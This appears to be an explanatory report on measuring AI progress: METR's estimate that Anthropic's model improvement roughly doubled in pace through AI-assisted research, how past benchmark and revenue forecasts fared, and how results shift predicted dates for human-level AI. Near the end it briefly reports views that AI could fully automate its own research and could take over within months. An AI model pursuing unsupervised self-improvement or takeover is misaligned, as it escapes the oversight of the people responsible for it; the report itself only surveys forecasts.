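Gains also vary with model size, which the average doesn't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the gain since 2012 to the move to the transformer (the network design used by all of the models above) and the shift from Kaplan's balance of parameters and text to Hoffmann's. Both changes help large models far more than small ones, so some of what looks like steady progress in methods may come from building larger models. These estimates are also based on loss, so they miss nearly everything that reinforcement learning adds.

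### How much of the work AI does

Developers now use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better methods, so part of the improvement in efficiency may come from AI itself. Anthropic's automation index estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude carries a piece of work through while people supervise it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It used its own models to make the ratings behind these estimates.

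Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds the work up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The index also leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead.

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the company's researchers estimated a median productivity gain of 2 times with Claude Opus 4.6 and an average gain of 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the best internal model estimated a gain of about 12 times. METR gave these polls very little weight because employees had answered quickly and informally on Slack. People also misjudge such effects; in a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers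 took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster.

Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, progress would not be 12 times faster. Suppose half the time on a project goes to waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of its former time, which makes it about 1.8 times faster.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code instead to estimate how much coding agents had increased a researcher's output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output if each line was as useful as before. His colleagues disagreed with his assumptions, and the assumption that each line was as useful is doubtful because AI systems can easily write extra code.

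### What METR found at Anthropic

METR could look for the effect in Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They also saw data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, the history of efficiency gains and spending on AI agents. Three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October.

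METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index became 1.9 times as fast. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the method of analysis.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Employees told METR that Claude contributed mainly as an assistant. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings,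 including that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, their report for the Associated Press, relay METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much. The bias could also run the other way. METR noted that scores on mathematics benchmarks had barely accelerated while AI systems were solving famous open problems, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

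METR also looked for shortages of compute, data or new ideas that might slow Anthropic within a year. It found no significant ones, but its view had changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scores but attributes part of the gain to Claude Mythos's much larger training run, since a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. If he is right, the larger run supplied about half a year of progress at the old rate, and Anthropic would need another such run to repeat it. METR's finding on compute doesn't fully rebut his argument, because compute can grow at a steady average rate while increasing in large steps from one model to the next.

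METR arrived at 1.4 a different way, by including other developers' models in the calculation. It gave two possible reasons for the lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. The other possibility is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the lower figure the misleading one.

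The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, proposes that Anthropic got its gains from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025 and looks much the same. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup, because they were not yet good enough, which is a reason to question crediting them with the second.

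This explanation fits the public scores at least as well as METR's does, and METR already allows that other causes mattered in late 2025. A late gain from reinforcement learning should put Anthropic's scores on a steeper but roughly straight line, as it did OpenAI's, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if Claude is doing more and more of the research. One year of scores from one company is too little data to distinguish the two explanations.

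METR may already have the evidence to decide. Rodriguez reports that the redacted material made METR take the twofold figure more seriously, and that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks the benchmark scores are only the part of the case that Anthropic let METR publish. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement for the most important claim, the 80% share.

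### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic had set a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which was a doubling of the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of a doubling as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two ...". The baseline is both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has achieved without such help. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to more acceleration.

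In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. But METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

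In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi notes, and a later one for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 times was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. That estimate is closer to Anthropic's September finding than it looks. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which is just short of a doubling.

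On 10 November, five days after METR published its report, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself did not appear to meet the threshold. The policy allows a decision based on expectation, which is sensible because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how large a speed-up it expected from them, and its forecasts for future models were among the material it had removed from METR's report.

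## How forecasts of the next year's progress turned out

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts of its future models, but since 2021 several groups have published numerical forecasts of AI progress that anyone could score on a set date. Forecasters have usually underestimated progress, especially in mathematics and AI companies' revenue, though they have sometimes overestimated it, as they did for a popular coding benchmark in 2025.

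### The Hypermind contest and a result on the last day

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The 60 to 70 contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in each of the next three years. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU, the set of exam questions, and MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. The other two tested whether a system could recognise actions in videos and whether it could still identify images altered to fool it (adversarial robustness).

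| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the contestants' 90% ranges. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the contestants had thought even a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Adversarial robustness was the only benchmark on which they overestimated progress.

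The size of the MATH error depended heavily on timing. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

Timing alone doesn't explain the contestants' error. They forecast 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, but Minerva almost reached the 2025 figure three years early. Timing doesn't explain the error on MMLU either, because Chinchilla had already scored about 68% in March 2022.

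### A better second year

Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that the contestants expected MATH scores to pass 50% by 2025, so his own forecast would have been even further off. In July 2022 he registered forecasts for June 2023, based on a one-hour exercise with his research group. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes the exercise, in which the group listed possible sources of improvement, made initial forecasts, discussed them and revised them.

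Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to what he expected. The combined forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better.

Hypermind's contestants did well on MATH but were again much too low on MMLU, although they had a month longer than Steinhardt. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt estimated that just combining the already published methods behind Google's Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla could have achieved 74.2%.

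Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 with further training, and he guesses that its gain of about 18 points breaks down as follows:

- 8 points from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions
- 5 points from a larger model
- 4 points from a better balance between model size and text
- 2 points from more training text
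- a loss of 1 point because the model had less training on mathematics than Minerva

He had anticipated most of these but forgotten that a larger model would usually also be trained on more text. The breakdown is only a guess, since OpenAI published so little about GPT-4.

Two good forecasts are too few to show that Steinhardt or Metaculus had become reliable. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Eli Lifland, who forecast in the Hypermind contest, cites a similar finding in a discussion of his *Personal forecasting retrospective*. He considers MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not enough to outweigh that earlier record.

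### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier tournaments. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks. One of these, QuALITY, tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages.

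| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off on all four. A common way to put a number on such errors is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For the Olympiad question, the two groups' probabilities give

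superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955

domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

If AI systems had not reached gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007. The experts therefore risked very little by giving the higher probability, and their forecast was better on average if the true chance of gold was above about 5.5%.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she exaggerates her doubt and reports 10%, or hedges and reports 50%, it is 0.25. In general, reporting p when one believes q adds (p − q)² to the expected score.

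The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. The experts gave gold almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their score was only 13% lower. A logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters. It also has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if it happens.

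Metaculus has reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, and disputes a claim that this is close to chance. A forecaster who always answered either 29% or 71%, and whose probabilities were accurate, would score about the same. Such forecasts are better than a coin flip but leave a lot of uncertainty. Metaculus says its users did better when they forecast a quantity, such as a benchmark score. It scored those forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the result be below x?"

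The experts' advantage did not hold across all 38 questions in the tournament, where superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The four AI outcomes are also weak evidence about either group's general skill, because all four depended on language models getting better at reading and reasoning.

Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. The experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion. Cottier estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million and that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 each year, which would have put them above $180 million by the end of 2024. Cotra, who criticised the forecast in 2023, thought a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. At Cottier's growth rate, costs would not reach $1 billion until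 late 2026, so her forecast may have been too high.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. The survey opened in late 2024, shortly before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best scores on some of the benchmarks while people were still answering. The table gives the median forecasts and the results, as Epoch AI reports them.

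| Question | Value at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
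| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did somewhat worse on benchmarks than Epoch AI's conclusion that they were mostly right would suggest. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but it later corrected that score to 72.6%, which makes the forecast almost 13 points too low. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from partly different tests.

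The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect because it combined two opposite errors. The median forecast from people who answered before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. OpenAI reported a score of 24% for o3 from its own test, while Epoch's highest figure for the same model was 18.7%. Forecasters who started from OpenAI's figure and expected similar gains would have ended up too high.

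Of all the benchmarks, Cybench, a test of hacking ability, had the least accurate forecasts. Of the few dozen people who explained their answers, some argued that the tasks were hard but didn't extend the existing trend in scores. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. This was a reasonable guess about developers' incentives, but it was wrong.

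Developers often featured SWE-bench Verified in their announcements, so forecasters expected them to concentrate on it and expected scores to keep climbing quickly until they approached 90%. Epoch estimated that 5–10% of the questions were faulty, so it doubted that they had held scores down. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited. Those flawed problems make up about a sixth of the benchmark, so faulty questions may have held scores down more than Epoch assumed.

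### Revenue, public concern and biological risk

The companies' revenue was almost twice the median forecast. AI Digest contributed to the error by supplying a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from AI Digest's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still more than $8 billion too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

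Epoch found little sign that respondents had confused annualised revenue, which projects a recent month or quarter over a full year, with the total for 2025. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the year's total.

Some forecasters expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading public concern within the year, but the share of Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem stayed below 1%.

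AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Under OpenAI's rules when the survey opened, a model was rated "high" if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat or meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known one.

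Many respondents had argued that models could not invent new threats, and Epoch thinks they were right. But they had overlooked that a model could also reach the rating by giving enough help to people with little training. Epoch thinks GPT-5.2 did this, and cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much models could help. However, the survey question depended on how OpenAI rated its own models, so the outcome does not show that anyone had measured such help in a laboratory.

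The respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and both ratings did. They gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise, but nobody could score this forecast because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

### Forecasts for 2026

FRI now regularly collects forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields. FRI also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

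In November and December 2025, FRI asked the panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

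This miss is less significant than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems. A reader of FRI's article pointed out that the four best models had previously solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, but with so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. However, forecasters were predicting the highest score by any model. The best of many noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one, so they should have given a higher number.

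In April and May 2026, FRI asked experts and superforecasters how long METR's 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

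The experts' figure is almost exactly what METR's original trend implies. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from the start of the survey, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. Doubling every four months, which is closer to the recent pace, would give 6.4 hours. METR changed its tasks in November, which complicates the final score. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon really is about 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is a tenth as long, as Claude Opus 4.5's roughly was, the result would be about four hours, above both medians.

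METR's own staff may also have underestimated progress. A comment on *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, relays an informal staff poll. On average, twelve staff members gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. The reported horizon of a working week exceeds both thresholds, although it comes from METR's new tasks.

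Traders on the same site underestimated progress in mathematics. A copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* shows that they at one point gave only a 4% chance that the best score would be 90% or higher by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the corrected problems. The traders may have had good reason to be cautious, since errors in the original problems could have held scores down. Manifold's rules allowed an updated version of the benchmark to count if it was of comparable difficulty.

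Cotra's ten forecasts about practical tasks, made in January 2026, give a more varied picture. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Area | Task given about 80% | Status in August | Task given about 20% | Status in August |
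|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a strong player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Making games | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent ten-hour text adventure, or an excellent visual novel | Not done |
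| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |

Cotra estimates that AI systems were reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Much of the difference comes from mathematics, while progress in logistics and video was roughly on schedule. Several of her judgements are uncertain. For example, AI systems had proved new theorems, but other people doubted that the systems could explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves. She also relied heavily on two AI models for the scoring, and they sometimes disagreed.

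### Possible reasons for the errors

Steinhardt considered whether the Hypermind contestants had been paid too little or had used an unsuitable tool. Average winnings were only about $80 per benchmark. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which could have made their ranges too narrow. Lifland, who had noticed the limit while forecasting MMLU, later gave a 40% chance that the result would have fallen within his 90% range without the limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

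For comparison, Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using software that didn't limit the distribution. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Better pay and software might therefore have fixed the MMLU forecast, but probably not the MATH one.

Forecasters' ranges were too narrow in some cases but not in others. In the AI Digest survey, people could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, about 87% of these ranges contained it, so if anything the ranges were too wide. The figure was 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. These percentages are less informative than they look, because each question has a single result and one surprise can fall outside many people's ranges at once.

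In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' main error on MATH was underestimating how high the score might go. Their median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. A year later, Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed 95% and a 7% chance that it would exceed 97.5%. Steinhardt attributes his better upper estimate to practice at setting ranges, which novices tend to make too narrow.

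Who takes part also matters, though less than one might expect. Steinhardt suggests that experts who register forecasts are more likely to be right than the colleagues whose casual remarks he had relied on in 2022. They may also think harder when they have to write down a number. The AI Digest respondents expected unusually fast AI progress, but those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project, which is known for forecasting very fast progress, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that its own staff did particularly well on Cybench but that some of them overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

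Some errors came from missing information rather than poor judgement, because developers already knew results that the forecasters did not. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament said in a comment on Steinhardt's article that he had skipped the MMLU question. He had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

The participants in the 2022 tournament expected too much of climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't fit the evidence either. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Within AI, according to Planned Obsolescence, researchers surveyed in 2016 expected too much progress in robotics and game playing and too little in language.

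### Extending the trend

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the assumption of no change, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

This comparison covers all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and renewable energy. FRI explains that the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore can't show that either method would have beaten people on the AI questions.

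Extrapolation has since worked well for some broad measures of AI. Cotra also predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, almost exactly what its recent growth of 15.5 points a year implied. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September.

ForecastBench is FRI's test of how well AI systems predict future events. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. AI systems' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. By extending that trend, FRI expected AI systems to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, FRI announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that they probably had.

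Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and AI systems are now answering different ones, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It adds that developers now know what kinds of questions to train for. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable and make it uncertain whether the forecast was right.

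Extrapolation also depends on choosing the right trend, as the difference between 3.4 and 6.4 hours for METR's time horizon shows. Sometimes there is no useful trend to extend. When Steinhardt's contest began in 2021, the record on MATH was 6.9%, and the benchmark's creators had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew. Anyone who extended that trend to June 2022 would probably have forecast less than the contestants' 12.7%, and so been even further from Minerva's 50.3%.

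## How new models move predictions of human-level AI

People change their predicted dates for human-level AI when a new model does better or worse than they expected. In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he now thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027, having previously favoured 2028. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), part of his reason was TasteVal, a new test of whether AI systems can design experiments and interpret the results correctly. It compares them with 24 human experts on eight tasks drawn from AI development. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost.

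How much that result changes a forecast depends on what the forecaster considers the main obstacle to human-level AI. Clark had already argued that creativity would decide how fast AI could improve itself, so for him the result made the main remaining obstacle look smaller. TasteVal doesn't test whether AI systems can choose which problem to study, so someone who thinks that is the main obstacle would have little reason to change her date. The result also comes from only eight tasks.

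### From a test result to a date

The simplest way to get a date is to extend a trend until it reaches a level that seems high enough. With METR's 50% time horizon, the calculation is

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If human-level AI requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, the horizon has to grow 167-fold, which takes about 7.4 doublings. In January 2026, METR's data gave three different doubling times, depending on where the trend line started.

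| Start of trend | Doubling time | Time for 7.4 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 years | November 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 years | September 2028 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 4.0 years | January 2030 |

The dates differ by more than two years, although all three trends come from the same measurements. A short trend reflects recent methods better but is based on fewer models. To address this, Epoch AI fits several kinds of curve and checks how well each one predicts data that wasn't used to fit it.

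The starting time horizon is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the low end gives a prediction of 3.1 years and the high end 1.8 years. The figures reported in November 2026, a horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months, give a predicted date of May 2028. Although Astra is a much better model than Opus 4.6, this date is six months later than the one in the first row of the table because that row uses a doubling time of 89 days, compared with about 110 days here.

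The required horizon is the hardest number to justify because nobody has measured it. If Claude Opus 4.5 is typical, a forecaster who requires 80% reliability instead of 50% starts from a horizon about a tenth as long. Reaching the required horizon then takes 3.3 more doublings, which adds more than a year to the forecast at 131 days per doubling.

### Why the same result moves people by different amounts

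Suppose a report is five times as likely to appear if AI is already greatly speeding up its own development as if it isn't. A reader who put the chance of such a speed-up at 30% before the report should now put it at 68%, and one who put it at 3% should now put it at 13%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same report, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 27 to 55 percentage points.

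The same new model may even move two forecasters' predictions in opposite directions. If the time horizon turns out to double every four months, a forecaster who had assumed seven months should predict an earlier date for human-level AI, and one who had assumed three should predict a later date.

METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and some people changed their predicted dates in response. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of them should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration. He put the chance of AI systems fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems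 could take over within 6 to 12 months. These three predictions are about different events, which partly explains why their dates differ.

Some of the disagreement comes from intuition. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project share a forecasting model and much of their evidence, but Kokotajlo usually predicts earlier dates. In a comment on the project's blog, Lifland guesses that their biggest difference outside the model's settings is a "pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding agents will be good enough.

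Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel changed their predictions of AI's impact very little between two surveys nine months apart. Both surveys asked them to rate the impact AI will have had by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. In the second survey, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

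### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers several times since 2016 when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, a change of only one year over a period in which GPT-3 and PaLM appeared. It then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is the obvious explanation for the 13-year drop, although the surveys can't prove it.

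The stability of forecasts before 2022 was not a sign of good judgement. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 and 2022 answers on 32 milestones. The 2022 respondents gave future dates for some milestones that AI systems had already reached, including 2027 for beating the best poker players, which an AI system had done in 2019. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more that the median researcher had expected to take between four and ten years.

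Alexander suggests that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something fairly hard, and give the same number whenever they are asked. If they did this consistently, their dates would have slipped by six years between the two surveys, whereas fixed dates would not have moved. The median slip was three years. In research mathematics, however, the expected date for AI to prove theorems fit for a top journal moved earlier, from 2066 to 2037. AI systems had arguably done this by August 2026.

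The wording of a question can shift forecasts more than any new model. In 2016, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Yet the median answer for occupations was 2138, 77 years later than the median for tasks. The gap had barely narrowed by 2023, when the medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Respondents answered questions about particular jobs before the one about all occupations, which may have made them think of the jobs that are hardest to automate.

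Forecasts also differ depending on whether researchers are asked for a date or a probability. In 2016, researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of managing a certain image-recognition task said 2020, while those who were asked for the chance that it would manage the task by 2026 said 50%. Alexander argues that most of them had never formed a view and made one up on the spot, so the wording could easily influence their answers.

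### Metaculus and the LEAP panel

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time, so their forecasts show the effect of individual releases better than a survey can. The site's question on "weakly general AI" asks when a single system will pass a college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test. Alexander recounts that the forecast started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then rose slowly, and fell again in April 2022, when Google published its paper on PaLM. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it.

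PaLM confirmed a trend that many users already believed in. One of them defended his revision by arguing that a predictable result still removes uncertainty. That is correct, but a result that most people expect should not move the median forecast by many years. Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, offered another explanation, which was that a big release prompts people to rethink the question and change their date. If so, some of the movement after a release has little to do with what the new model can do.

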